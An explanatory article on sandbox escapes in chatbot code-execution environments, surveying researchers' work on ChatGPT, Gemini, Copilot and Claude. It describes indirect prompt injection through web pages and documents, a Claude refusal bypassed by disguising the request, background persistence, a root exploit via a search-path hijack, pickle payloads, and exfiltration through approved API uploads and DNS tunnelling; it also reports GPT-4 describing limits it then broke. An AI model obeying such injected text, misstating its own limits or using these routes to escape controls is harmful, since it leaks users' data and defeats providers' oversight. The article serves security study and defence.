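# Sandbox escape in hosted code-execution environments for chatbots

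## How a chatbot runs code, and what its sandbox must keep apart

A hosted code-execution environment is a machine, run by the company behind a chatbot, on which the chatbot runs programs and opens files for its users. Language models are poor at long arithmetic, and a model on its own cannot open a spreadsheet. Since 2023 providers have addressed these limits by having the model write a short program, running it on a server, and giving the model the result. OpenAI launched this feature in ChatGPT as Code Interpreter and later renamed it Advanced Data Analysis. Microsoft 365 Copilot also runs code for its users, and Anthropic's Claude models have a tool that, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, runs Python and Bash (the usual Linux command language) in a container.

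Almost any program can end up on such a machine. The user may have asked for it, the model may have written it badly, or a stranger may have put instructions for it in a file. So the provider surrounds the machine with a sandbox, a set of restrictions meant to keep the code away from the provider's other computers, the internet, other customers, and the rest of the user's account. A sandbox escape is any breach of those restrictions. Many security writers use the term only for a breakout onto the underlying machine, but that is too narrow for a chatbot, because a user's email can leak even when the underlying machine is intact.

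### From upload to answer

A user might upload a spreadsheet of sales figures and ask which products did worse this quarter. The request goes first to an orchestrator, ordinary software on the provider's servers that passes messages between the model and its tools. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes OpenAI's orchestrator in the interface for outside developers. The orchestrator gathers the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and the instructions for each tool, and sends them all to the model. The model replies with code but cannot run it, and so, as the paper puts it, "actually only proposes a tool call".

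The orchestrator forwards the proposal to the container and adds whatever the code prints to the text the model reads next. The model may then propose more code, and the loop repeats until the model replies without proposing any. The model can also propose several commands at once, which the orchestrator runs in parallel in separate sessions. If the output is very long, the orchestrator keeps the beginning and the end, up to a cap, and marks the gap.

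Every command passes through software that the provider controls, so the provider can check it there. But in the loop Xu and colleagues describe, no person approves the code before it runs. Anyone who can influence what the model writes can therefore control what the machine runs without logging in.

The code runs in a container, a group of processes (running programs) with its own view of files and network. From inside, the container looks like a complete computer, but its programs depend on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which hands out memory, opens files and sends network traffic for every other program. Containers on the same host, the physical or virtual machine underneath, normally share that host's kernel. A flaw in the kernel can therefore give code in one container a way into the host and from there into the neighbouring containers, so some providers add a further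 layer, such as a small virtual machine with its own kernel. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the developer documentation for the feature, defines a container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", which can confuse newcomers because engineers usually distinguish containers from virtual machines.

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trend Micro in 2025, gives a detailed outside account of ChatGPT's container. Park asked ChatGPT to run code that reported on its surroundings. When a conversation needed to run code or accept a file, ChatGPT launched a container running Debian 12, a common version of Linux. The container ran on Docker, widely used software for building and running containers, and was managed by Kubernetes, which starts and removes containers across many hosts. Inside the container, a small web server communicated with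 OpenAI's backend. It received uploaded files, returned finished ones, and passed code to a long-lived Python process that ran it. Programmers call this interpreter process a Jupyter kernel, but it is separate from the Linux kernel.

The interpreter process keeps running between calls, so the model can load the spreadsheet in one step and chart it in the next. Anything else the code leaves in memory also stays there.

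The spreadsheet can cause trouble before the user gets an answer. In the developer product, any file in the model's input goes into the container automatically, and Park found that ChatGPT tried to parse a workbook on upload. In June 2024, a workbook with a hyperlink in one cell made the interpreter process fail. The web server passed the error to OpenAI's backend, which was apparently built to receive a result such as a list of sheet names, and the user saw only a generic failure message. By December 2024, ChatGPT handled the same file properly. Park had to infer the internal steps, and the test leaked no data, so the case for calling this a vulnerability is weak. The test is more useful for showing how data from a file reaches a parser inside the sandbox, and how the sandbox's output becomes input for servers outside it.

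The printed result then goes back to the model as text. OpenAI publicly ranks the messages a model reads by authority, with system messages first, followed by the developer's, the user's, the model's own and finally tool output. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a passage from the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, that also told models to treat any instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information. But the model has to apply this rule itself, and it sometimes does so wrongly. Linux blocks an ordinary account from opening a protected file, but nothing comparable stops a model from acting on a sentence in a spreadsheet cell. The design also requires some trust, because the loop only works if the model acts on its code's output.

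### Accounts, network services and time limits

skadilabs' *Playing in the ChatGPT Sandbox*, a hobbyist's tour of a container image built on 10 December 2025, found much the same layout as Park had: Debian 12, a web server, and a Jupyter process behind it. The user's code ran under an ordinary account. Root is the account with full rights inside a Linux system, and skadilabs tried to gain extra rights and failed, without describing the attempts. The post concludes that everything in the container ran without root. Its own list of processes shows otherwise, with the supervising program and several helper scripts running as root. That is a common arrangement and no flaw in itself, though it does mean that a mistake in one of those helpers could give an ordinary account full rights.

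Root in a container is not automatically root on the host, because the restrictions around the container still apply. What an attacker gains is the ability to change things inside the container that the ordinary account cannot touch, possibly including the web server that talks to the backend. (Park writes that only root had access to that server's folder. This sits oddly with the appendix of the same paper, where Park downloads the server's source code through an ordinary conversation. Perhaps anyone could read the files and only root could change them.)

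Egress is traffic leaving the environment, and published accounts differ on how much of it ChatGPT allowed. Park reported that the sandbox blocked internet access. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that it blocked direct outbound requests in January 2026. skadilabs described the container as open to outbound traffic, citing a network trace towards Google, but this is weak evidence because the only visible stop in the trace is an internal gateway. The trace does list a numeric address for google.com, so something had looked the name up. The container's settings pointed to a name resolver, a service that turns names into addresses, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A container can have no internet access in the ordinary sense and still send lookups to a service that communicates with the outside.

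Another such service is a package server, an internal store of software libraries for machines that cannot download them from the public internet. Willison saw ChatGPT install libraries while direct requests stayed blocked, because OpenAI had pointed the installation tools at an internal server, apparently running JFrog Artifactory. ChatGPT could now also run Bash directly, along with ten more programming languages, and Willison found no documentation for any of this. The arrangement changed again within months. By 30 August 2026, when Willison (2026) published *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, ordinary chats could no longer install packages, according to the summary by news.baeke.info (2026), while ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, had real internet access. Any claim about what "the ChatGPT sandbox" permits therefore needs a date and a product name.

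OpenAI has published its design for controlling outbound traffic from developers' containers. Xu and colleagues describe a proxy that every outbound request must pass through. The proxy allows requests only to listed destinations and lets the provider observe the traffic. The container holds placeholders instead of real passwords and keys, and the proxy substitutes the real ones only in requests to approved destinations. Code that takes over the container therefore has no usable key to steal, though it may still be able to misuse a key by sending requests to the approved destination.

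Time limits restrict an attacker too, but the limit on a single program is much shorter than the life of a container. skadilabs found that ChatGPT killed a running program after about 60 seconds. In OpenAI's developer product, a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then permanently discards its data. Any operation on the container restarts the 20-minute limit, and a follow-up question can use the same container as the question before it. Park found that ChatGPT sessions could last several hours.

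That difference allows persistence, where attacker code keeps running after the request that started it ends. Park showed a background program that kept running until the ChatGPT session closed. It is unclear whether the 60-second limit of December 2025 would have stopped it, because skadilabs did not test programs that detach and run in the background.

Recycling the container ends this kind of persistence because the next one starts from a clean image, but this remedy is less complete in newer products. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, found that Work copies its workspace to lasting storage and restores it onto fresh, isolated machines as needed. A running process should end with the old machine, but a tampered file is restored with the rest of the workspace. This matters for people who don't subscribe to Work too, since OpenAI planned, as of August 2026, to merge it into ordinary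 chat by the end of the year.

### Which crossings count

A chatbot's sandbox is meant to run code, so an attacker who runs some there has achieved nothing yet. In the July 2024 rules of its bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, OpenAI put code execution inside the Python sandbox out of scope and called it "an intended product feature." Researchers who thought they had got outside had to include the output of a standard command that identifies the system. OpenAI printed a sample of the output from inside the sandbox, which showed a Linux kernel dated 2016 and an account called "sandbox". A kernel that old is an odd match for Debian 12, which came out in 2023, so some extra layer was probably responding in place of the host's real kernel.

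That November, Willison (2024) quoted the rule in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* and called it significantly more useful than the official documentation. On the same day, Figueroa (2024) published a long walkthrough of the container's files and folders in *Prompt Injecting Your Way to Shell*, all of which the rule permitted.

Parts of the 2024 wording are now out of date. For example, the account that skadilabs found in December 2025 had a different name, so the old sample would no longer help a researcher much. In June 2026 OpenAI still referred researchers to the programme's own page for detailed rules. OpenAI (2026) had widened what it pays for in March 2026 by opening a separate Safety Bug Bounty. This covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Reports of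 access beyond a user's permissions go to the older security programme. Paying for reports of hijackings suggests that OpenAI does not think its order of authority always holds.

Four crossings, then, do count as escapes.

Code may escape from the container to the host. From there it may reach the other containers on that machine and the credentials the host uses to connect to the provider's other systems.

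Code in the container may reach the outside network, either through a gap in the blocking or through a service that the provider left open for another purpose, such as the name resolver. This outbound access, called egress, may do the user little harm if the container holds nothing private. If the container holds a company's sales figures, the code can send them out. A connection that works in both directions also lets an attacker send new instructions in.

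It may reach another account, meaning another customer's files, conversation or container. It could get there through the host or through any service that different customers' containers share, such as a package server.

It may also reach the user's own conversation or connected services, such as email and cloud storage. Unlike the other crossings, this one may not involve the Linux kernel. The container holds the uploaded files, while the conversation and the permission to use connected services sit outside, with the model and the software around it. Code in the container can influence the model by printing text for it to read. Work can connect to Slack, email, calendars, Drive and hundreds of other services, so a successful crossing can expose far more than one uploaded file.

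### The user as attacker and the user as victim

How much each crossing matters depends on who the attacker is. Suppose first that it is the user, who can open an account and ask for any code they like. The user already owns every file in the container and the whole conversation, so they gain nothing by reaching those. The crossings into the host and other accounts matter most. Network access matters too, because the container may be able to reach internal services that outsiders can't, or may serve as a base for attacks on third parties. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests is a poor defence against this attacker, who can reword a request as often as they like, so the restrictions have to hold even when the code inside is entirely hostile.

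Data theft through a stolen password has little to do with the sandbox. Park notes that an intruder who has logged in can read the victim's conversations and stored memories directly, and can also take uploaded documents while the session is still active.

In the other position, the user is the victim and the attacker never logs in. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a file, page or message that a chatbot reads and follows as if they came from its user. Our user with the sales figures, for example, might have received the spreadsheet from a supplier. If the model follows instructions hidden in it, the resulting code runs with the same rights as code the user asked for. The attacker's targets are now the user's conversation and connected services, and access to the outside network matters because the attacker has to get the stolen data out. The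 attacker doesn't need to reach the host to do this, though reaching it could make the damage much worse.

Park argues that the sandbox holds nothing sensitive, so attackers are mostly after conversations, memories and uploaded documents. But uploaded documents are in the sandbox, which weakens the argument a little, and Park's own demonstration depends on their being there. In it, an injected instruction starts a background program that watches for Word and Excel files and replaces their links with the attacker's. The user finishes editing, downloads the altered document and perhaps emails it to colleagues.

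Blocking egress would not have prevented this, because the user takes the file out of the sandbox manually. Park recommends disabling or limiting background processes and checking files for unexpected changes, and both measures are directly relevant here. The demonstration assumes that the injection succeeds, and Park did not measure how often ChatGPT would obey such an instruction when it came from a document.

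Chatbots often don't display everything they run, so a victim might not notice an attack. In a hidden tool call, the model runs code or another tool while reasoning, and the user sees no output. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), guidance for people who run the gpt-oss models themselves, explains that a model can call tools in the middle of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. It also advises against showing the raw chain of thought to end users.

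ChatGPT gives users a partial view of the code it runs. Willison found that clicking the line showing how long the model thought opens an Activity panel with the commands and their output, and he believed the model could not fake those logs. But the user has to open the panel and recognise a hostile command among the legitimate ones. The presence of commands alone would not be a warning to someone who uploaded a spreadsheet and asked about sales, because they already expect ChatGPT to have run some code.

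## 2023 to 2025: uploaded files, shared containers and the first root access

In November 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned that a web page could make ChatGPT send its user's uploaded files to an attacker. OpenAI had recently combined file uploads, code execution and web browsing for paying subscribers, and the attack used all three. The page contained instructions for ChatGPT to gather the contents of the upload folder, append them to a web address the attacker controlled, and load that address. The attacker's server then received the files in an ordinary page request.

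Avram Piltch, editor-in-chief of the technology site Tom's Hardware, reproduced the attack in *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*. Piltch uploaded a text file containing a made-up password and access key, as a programmer might when testing a script, then pasted in the address of a web page that contained a weather forecast and the attack's instructions. ChatGPT summarised the forecast and also sent the password to Piltch's server. The attack also worked on a data file of the kind people upload to make charts. Over several days it succeeded often but not always. Sometimes ChatGPT refused to open the page or transmit the data, and sometimes it produced a link that the user had to click before any data was sent.

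The attack requires the user to paste in the address of a page containing the instructions, which Piltch admitted might seem far-fetched. But an attacker who can post a comment on a page the user has good reason to trust can put the instructions there.

The container's network block may have worked throughout. ChatGPT probably loaded web pages with a browsing tool that ran outside the container. In that case, the code inside only had to print the files for the model to read, and the browsing tool sent their contents out. The mistake was to treat a web page as information only, when a model may also take its text as instructions. A provider can't rely on the model to tell the two apart every time, but software outside the model can refuse to load an address the user never supplied, or ask the user first.

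OpenAI adopted a check of roughly this kind for images. Rehberger had told the company in April 2023 that ChatGPT could display an image from an address containing the user's data. The user's browser would then send the data when it fetched the image. The first fix arrived in December, according to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. ChatGPT's web app began checking with an OpenAI server that an address was safe before displaying the image. At first, the check covered only the web app.

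### One container for every GPT

Rehberger reported another weakness in November 2023, this time in the container itself. OpenAI had just started letting users build and publish custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and reference files. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger showed that a user's ordinary chats and all the GPTs they opened ran code in the same container and kept their files in the same folder.

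Different users had separate containers. But someone who gave ChatGPT a spreadsheet of their personal finances and later opened a stranger's GPT had, without knowing it, given that GPT the spreadsheet as well. To check this, Rehberger created a file in an ordinary chat and then looked for it from a custom GPT. The GPT could read the file and overwrite it, and both chats reported the same machine name. (Piltch had written that every chat started a new machine. Rehberger's matching names are better evidence, at least for chats close together in time.)

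The shared container also exposed files belonging to the builders of custom GPTs. As soon as a custom GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied its builder's reference files into the shared folder, where any other GPT the same user opened could read them. Users could delete individual files but could not reset the container, and Rehberger couldn't tell when it would expire.

A malicious GPT would still have needed a way to send the files out. Rehberger had already built a GPT that used the image trick to send details of a consenting victim's conversation to a server.

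OpenAI had known about the shared folder for months. In May 2023, someone with little background in security spent about 20 hours exploring an early version of Code Interpreter and described the results in *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They wrote a file in one conversation and read it in another, after the model told them conversations shared no memory. A commenter who said they had helped build the feature replied that OpenAI gave each user only one sandbox, and called the overlap "a bit surprising (though it has no security impact)".

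That view was reasonable when every conversation in an account belonged to the same user, but it slightly understated the risk even then. A hostile web page or document in one conversation could influence the code that ran there, and that code could reach files from another. Custom GPTs made the problem much worse by letting a stranger write the instructions for a whole conversation, publish them, and wait for people to upload their files. OpenAI could no longer assume that everything running under a person's account served that person.

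Rehberger recommended that OpenAI give every GPT session its own container and scan published GPTs for hidden malicious instructions. Separate containers are a much stronger control, since an attacker can reword instructions until a scanner misses them. OpenAI confirmed the security problem but didn't answer later questions about its status, and Rehberger published after more than 90 days. By then OpenAI had turned Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. It fixed the container sharing in May 2024. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had apparently never carried files over between chats.

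### The dispute over a visible interior

Marco Figueroa, who manages bug-bounty programmes for generative AI at Mozilla, came across ChatGPT's container by accident in the same month. Figueroa asked ChatGPT to tidy up some Python code and got an error about a missing directory, which suggested that there was a real file system behind the chat. Figueroa then listed its contents by asking in plain English. Over the following months Figueroa browsed the system folders, uploaded and ran scripts, moved files, and persuaded custom GPTs to reveal their instructions and reference files.

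BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported in November 2024 that Figueroa had submitted five flaws to OpenAI. OpenAI showed interest in only one, which the article didn't identify, and gave no plans to restrict access further. BleepingComputer ran its own tests and found that the ordinary account couldn't open some sensitive files. Neither its tests nor Figueroa's reached beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's rules allowed rewards of up to $20,000, and Figueroa had hoped for one before reading that the rules excluded code execution inside the sandbox.

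In Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, Figueroa called the access "a pure design flaw" and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't documented it. Figueroa argued that the more attackers can learn about the inside of a sandbox, the sooner one will find a zero-day (a flaw the provider doesn't yet know about) and break out. An OpenAI representative denied that there was any vulnerability or unexpected behaviour and said the research contained "technical inaccuracies". Dark Reading asked for specifics but reported none.

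Evidence from 2023 suggests that OpenAI intended to give users this much access, although BleepingComputer doubted it because someone who moved the wrong file could break their own sandbox. The LessWrong explorer had found a note from OpenAI inside the container that thanked users for trying the feature and told them to expect to see and modify files. The commenter who claimed to have worked on the feature wrote that OpenAI didn't intend the Python interpreter or the model to provide any security boundary, and that nothing in the container was private, including the code OpenAI used to run the service. They compared it to renting a virtual machine from Amazon, where users expect to be able to look around.

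Much of the confusion came from asking the model about its own limits. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter* lists six rules that GPT-4 said it followed and then broke. For example, it said it couldn't run system commands, then ran them. It also described resource limits, but the tester got it to write more than 80 gigabytes of files within minutes. When readers objected that the model had probably made up some of these rules, the tester agreed and guessed that this was true of at least a third. The network block was the only restriction that held. A standard network tool had been removed, so the tester used a Python library instead, but still couldn't reach the internet.

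OpenAI has the better argument in general. A service that runs any program a user likes can't sensibly hide its own files from those programs, and a sandbox isn't safe if its security depends on nobody seeing inside. Figueroa's worry about attackers is still reasonable. Park, in the Trend Micro study, downloaded the source code of the web server that links the container to OpenAI's backend. That code would help attackers look for a flaw in the link, although hiding it would only have slowed them down.

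OpenAI's argument is weaker for files that belong to someone other than the user, such as the reference files a builder adds to a custom GPT. Figueroa told Dark Reading that people had put their organisations' confidential data into custom GPTs without realising that others could get it out. OpenAI replied that its documentation warned builders not to include anything they didn't want users to know, and that it showed a warning about downloads on the screen for adding files. So OpenAI knew that users could get these files, but left builders to prevent leaks themselves.

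Figueroa also found that someone with a link to a shared conversation could open a file from it while logged in to a different account. This is much less serious than a break-in because the owner has to share the conversation first, but a person who shares a chat about a spreadsheet may not expect to share the spreadsheet too. Of everything Figueroa demonstrated, this comes closest to crossing a boundary between accounts.

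### Internal files in Google's Gemini sandbox

Google was more interested in what researchers could find inside its sandbox. In 2024 it invited Roni Carta and Justin Gardner to a hacking event in Las Vegas and gave them early access to a new version of its Gemini chatbot, which could run Python. Carta (2025) recalled in *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* that a member of Google's security team suggested looking in the sandbox for data that shouldn't have been there.

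The sandbox used gVisor, Google's software for isolating programs from the host's kernel. gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles them with its own, smaller set of kernel functions. Google was offering $100,000 for an escape, and Carta knew of nobody who had managed one. The pair used Python to list the sandbox's files instead of attempting an escape, and found a 579-megabyte program among them.

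Every outbound connection they tried failed, including domain-name lookups. But a code-execution service has to show users what their code prints, so they printed the program as text, a piece at a time, and reassembled it on their own computer. This took most of a night. No network control could have stopped it, because the data left through the chat. A limit on total output would have slowed them down, but the only dependable protection is to keep confidential files out of the container.

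Google believed it had done that. The program contained internal source code, which looked like a serious leak until the pair learned that Google's security team had approved the code for release before launch. After that review, however, Google's build system, which turns source code into a finished program, had added security definitions that the program didn't need. The system includes them automatically whenever it detects that a program might need them to enforce internal rules. The definitions described how Google classifies user data and how its systems represent credentials and permissions. They held no user data, but Google treats them as highly confidential. The event's organisers gave Carta and Gardner the award for most valuable hacker.

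The reviewers had checked the source code, but the finished program that users received contained more than the code they had reviewed. A provider can prevent this by inspecting the final container image just before release, on the assumption that users will read all of it.

Carta and Gardner also learned that Gemini's sandboxes didn't all have the same rights. When a user pressed a button to run code, the sandbox had no access to other Google services. When Gemini ran code as part of its own plan, for example to look up a flight, the sandbox could send requests to services such as Google Flights through a channel Google kept open for it. By planting instructions in Gemini's planning step, the pair sometimes got their code into what appeared to be this more privileged sandbox.

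They hoped to use it to read files on Google's internal systems through one type of request. Google's security team found that code in the sandbox couldn't make that request, because Google treated all such code as untrusted and filtered each of its service calls outside the sandbox. Carta still thought the approach had potential, because an attacker who can run code can trigger and combine actions much more reliably than one who has to persuade the model to take each action.

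### Why opening a file is risky

Figueroa, Carta and Gardner all typed their own requests. An attacker who has no access to the chat can use an uploaded file instead. This works well because the user uploads the file willingly, and complicated software has to read it before anyone can tell what it contains.

A modern Word or Excel file is a compressed archive of smaller files, mostly written in XML, a text format for structured data. Even a single link in a spreadsheet cell involves several of these parts, because the sheet and the link's destination are stored separately and other parts record how they connect. According to Park, ChatGPT read workbooks with the Python library pandas, which used another library, openpyxl, to read the parts and follow their connections. A malformed part can make such a library stop with an error or use up the machine's memory. If the library has a more serious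 flaw, a file may be able to make it do something it was not designed to do.

In June 2024, Park's workbook caused an unhandled error in ChatGPT's interpreter process. Park suspected a malformed link but also described the workbook as ordinary data with a link in one cell, so the cause is uncertain. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, the shorter web version of the study, Park wrote that attackers could use this kind of weakness to crash services or inject malicious content, though the test itself produced only an error message. The test supports one of Park's recommendations, to check data in both directions. The provider's servers should reject anything from the sandbox that isn't in the expected format, just as the sandbox should reject a malformed upload.

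Apache Tika, free software that extracts text from many kinds of document, had a far more serious parser flaw. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* rates it critical and extends an earlier entry for the same flaw to more of Tika's packages. Attackers could trigger it with a crafted form in a PDF. XML allows a document to include a placeholder for the contents of another file or web address. If the parser fills in these placeholders without checking them, a document can make it read private files on the machine or contact other servers. The usual fix is to turn this feature off when reading documents from outside.

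Microsoft's Copilot sandbox was running a Tika server in April 2025, though there is no published report that this flaw affected Copilot. Such a parser belongs in a sandbox, because an attacker who takes over the parser still has to get past the sandbox's restrictions. The same flaw would be more dangerous on a server that handled many customers' uploads.

Some file formats can run code even when the library reading them has no flaw. The best-known example in Python is pickle, which programmers use to save data such as tables and trained models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading a malicious file, a step called deserialisation, can run arbitrary code. The Python documentation therefore carries a prominent warning to load pickle data only from trusted sources.

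*Dual Critical Failures* (Aizen, 2025) reported that ChatGPT's sandbox would run code hidden in a pickle file. The paper is self-published and is weaker evidence than the other work described here. It is dated February 2025 and describes research that ended in January, but it dates its evidence for the pickle test to October 2025. The basic result is still easy to believe, because loading a pickle file can run code contained in it.

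OpenAI dismissed the report. Aizen compared this unfavourably with Meta's handling of a pickle flaw in Llama Stack, its toolkit for AI applications. In October 2024, Meta took 11 days to fix the flaw by switching to a format that holds only data. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, because any ChatGPT user could already run code in the sandbox by asking, whereas running code on a company's application server gives an attacker access they weren't supposed to have.

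A malicious pickle file lets whoever made it choose the code that runs. If a colleague forwards a saved data table and the user asks ChatGPT to open it, the model writes one harmless-looking line to load the file, and code hidden inside starts running next to the user's other uploads. The hidden code never appears in the conversation, so the model has no chance to refuse it. Providers can refuse to load pickle files by default, or open them in a separate, otherwise empty container.

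A file can also contain plain-language instructions for the model. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* shows ChatGPT following instructions in a crafted Word document. This one example doesn't establish how often the technique works, but it makes the attack Park demonstrated, in which a background program replaces links, more plausible. If OpenAI had still been giving each user a single container, one hostile document could presumably have tampered with the files from all of that user's GPTs.

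Scanning for known malicious code would be a weak defence here because, as Park explained, an attacker can encode the program or change how it looks each time without changing what it does. The provider has more control over what such a program can do. It can restrict background programs and watch for behaviour such as a process that keeps checking a folder and rewriting whatever appears there.

### Root in Microsoft Copilot

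All of these experiments ran with the rights of an ordinary account. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes gaining root access inside the container that Microsoft used for its chatbot. Vaisha Bernard, of the European security company Eye Security, began exploring after Microsoft quietly added a live Python sandbox to the business version of Copilot in April 2025. Copilot ran most of the commands it was given, though Bernard sometimes had to coax it.

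The layout resembled ChatGPT's. A Jupyter process ran the code, and a small program passed code in from Microsoft's servers and sent the results back. The code ran under an ordinary account in a group whose members can normally act as root, but Microsoft had left out the program they need to do so.

A few scripts in the container did run as root, much as skadilabs would later find in ChatGPT's. One of them used a standard Linux utility to check every two seconds that Jupyter was still running. The script gave only the utility's name, not its location, so Linux searched a list of folders for it in order. The ordinary account could write to a folder that came before the real utility's, and a substitute program placed there would run as root.

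Whoever wrote the script assumed that the name would always run the system's own utility. Giving the utility's full path closes this hole, as does removing any folder that an ordinary account can change from root's search path. The script could also have dropped its root privileges before making the check, as it already did for most of its other commands.

Bernard wrote that root access had gained "Absolutely nothing!" The folder reserved for root's files was empty, and the logs held nothing of interest. Microsoft had patched every known method of breaking out to the host, and the container allowed no outgoing traffic. Bernard reported the flaw on 18 April 2025. On 25 July Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and rated it moderate. Microsoft paid only for flaws it rated important or critical, so Bernard received no money, only an acknowledgement on a web page.

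The root access gave control of one temporary container, although the post's title suggests control of Copilot as a whole. "Moderate" seems a fair rating on the evidence Bernard gives, but the search was limited. Bernard looked for interesting files and known ways out, and describes no attempt to use root to interfere with the program that reported back to Microsoft's servers. Root would have made such an attempt easier, and the result would have been better evidence of the risk than an empty folder was.

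Aizen's self-published test of ChatGPT's sandbox also includes several failed attempts to gain root, which are useful because researchers rarely publish their failures. Aizen tried three well-known Linux exploits and credited a different control with stopping each:

| Exploit | Control that Aizen credits | What the control does |
|---|---|---|
| PwnKit (2021) | The "no new privileges" setting | Prevents a program from gaining more rights than the one that started it |
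| Dirty Pipe (2022) | Seccomp | Limits which requests a program can make to the kernel |
| Dirty COW (2016) | Kernel patches | Remove the flaw itself |

An attempt to start a privileged container through Kubernetes also failed, which Aizen attributed to Kubernetes' own policies. The paper offers little evidence for any of these attributions, and some may be wrong, since an exploit can also fail because the program it targets isn't installed or because the kernel was never vulnerable. The general result, that known exploits didn't work against these containers in 2025, is more convincing than the details because it agrees with Bernard's experience in Copilot and with skadilabs' failure to gain extra rights in ChatGPT.

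### What people believed at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, the common view was that root inside a disposable container was a minor problem. Microsoft had rated it moderate. OpenAI, in its published rules, asked researchers for proof that they had got outside the sandbox, which root inside it would not provide. Bernard had gained root but could find no use for it. The evidence was limited, and most of it came from people who spent a few hours or days looking around.

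The view depended on the host boundary withstanding undiscovered flaws. Patching known exploits is necessary, but it can't show that the boundary will withstand unknown ones. For Copilot, that assumption no longer held after Rubrik Zero Labs reported a full escape from its container to the host in 2026.

It also depended on the container being disposable in practice. But ChatGPT sessions could last for hours, during which the user might upload more files and trust the results. An attacker with root can alter the programs that will open those files and interfere with any tamper detection in the container. In August 2026 researchers described an attack on ChatGPT that started with a spreadsheet and gave the attacker lasting control of the sandbox.

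The value of root access also depended on the files in the container, which users uploaded for the chatbot to work on. Before May 2024, a ChatGPT container could hold files from several GPTs at once, so root access to it would have been more useful to an attacker than root access to the container Bernard explored. The servers outside also had to treat every reply from the container as potentially hostile, because someone with root access could rewrite the program that sent the replies.

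Finally, the container had to stay cut off from the network. Microsoft had switched off outgoing traffic from Copilot's container, so Bernard could send nothing out. But the container already included a proxy for web traffic, which Bernard thought was preparation for a future update that would switch it on.

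## Late 2025 to March 2026: data leaves through permitted network services

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could take data out of Claude's container through an address that Anthropic allowed. Anthropic had recently let code in the container make network requests. By default the code could reach only a short list of approved addresses, so that Claude could install software libraries. The first address on the list was api.anthropic.com, which developers use to reach Anthropic's models from their own programs.

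Developers can also upload files through that address. Each request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the developer's account to Anthropic. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which a document contains instructions for Claude and a key to the attacker's account. When a user asks Claude to summarise the document, Claude follows the instructions. It uses its memory feature to find the user's last conversation, saves the text in the container and uploads it with the attacker's key. The attacker then opens the file in their own account. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, and the attacker could use several.

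The attack worked the first time Rehberger tried it, but Claude then refused repeatedly, apparently because a key written out in the text looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually disguised the request well enough that Claude complied. No other safeguard stopped the attack, because Anthropic's filter checked where a request was going but not whose account would receive the data.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model-safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. On 30 October it said such leaks were in scope after all and blamed a mistake in its process. Anthropic already knew about the general risk. Its help page, *Create and edit files with Claude*, warns that a stranger's instructions could trick Claude into leaking data through the sandbox, and recommends watching Claude and stopping it if it does something unexpected.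 Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables data leak via prompt* reports that the company told the press much the same.

This advice is demanding for someone who only wanted a summary. Even technical users don't seem to watch closely for long. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, approved about 93% of permission requests.

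The route stayed open for months. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same upload working in Cowork, an agent for office tasks that works in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Anthropic had released Cowork two days earlier. Claude sent the attacker a loan estimate from a folder the user had connected, without asking for approval. The main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test. In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported the route in an ordinary Claude chat with no connected services, with the instructions hidden in a link that filled in the user's prompt.

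Anthropic later wrote that it had thought of its list as a filter on destinations and should have thought of it as a "capability grant". By approving its own address, it had approved everything anyone could do there, including uploads to a stranger's account. Its fix for Cowork is a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic only if the request carries that session's temporary credential, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic put the proxy on the user's side because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests. It describes this fix only for Cowork. Luz's post, updated two days after Anthropic's account, still listed the upload route in ordinary chats among the problems Anthropic was working on.

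OpenAI had a stricter rule for ChatGPT's container, which could not open direct connections to the internet but could still look up domain names.

### How a name lookup carries data

A program uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numeric address for a name such as example.com. It sends the name to a resolver, usually run by its own network, and the resolver queries other servers until it reaches the one that holds the records for that name. The domain's owner chooses that server and can run it themselves.

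DNS tunnelling uses this search to carry messages. Suppose an attacker owns a domain, runs its name server, and has code running in a chatbot's container. The code encodes a small piece of the stolen data as letters and digits, puts them in front of the attacker's domain, and looks up the resulting name. The container contacts only the provider's resolver, which it is allowed to use. The name is new to the resolver, so the resolver passes the query on, and the attacker's server receives and records the full name. Even if the lookup then fails, the attacker has the data, because it was part of the name.

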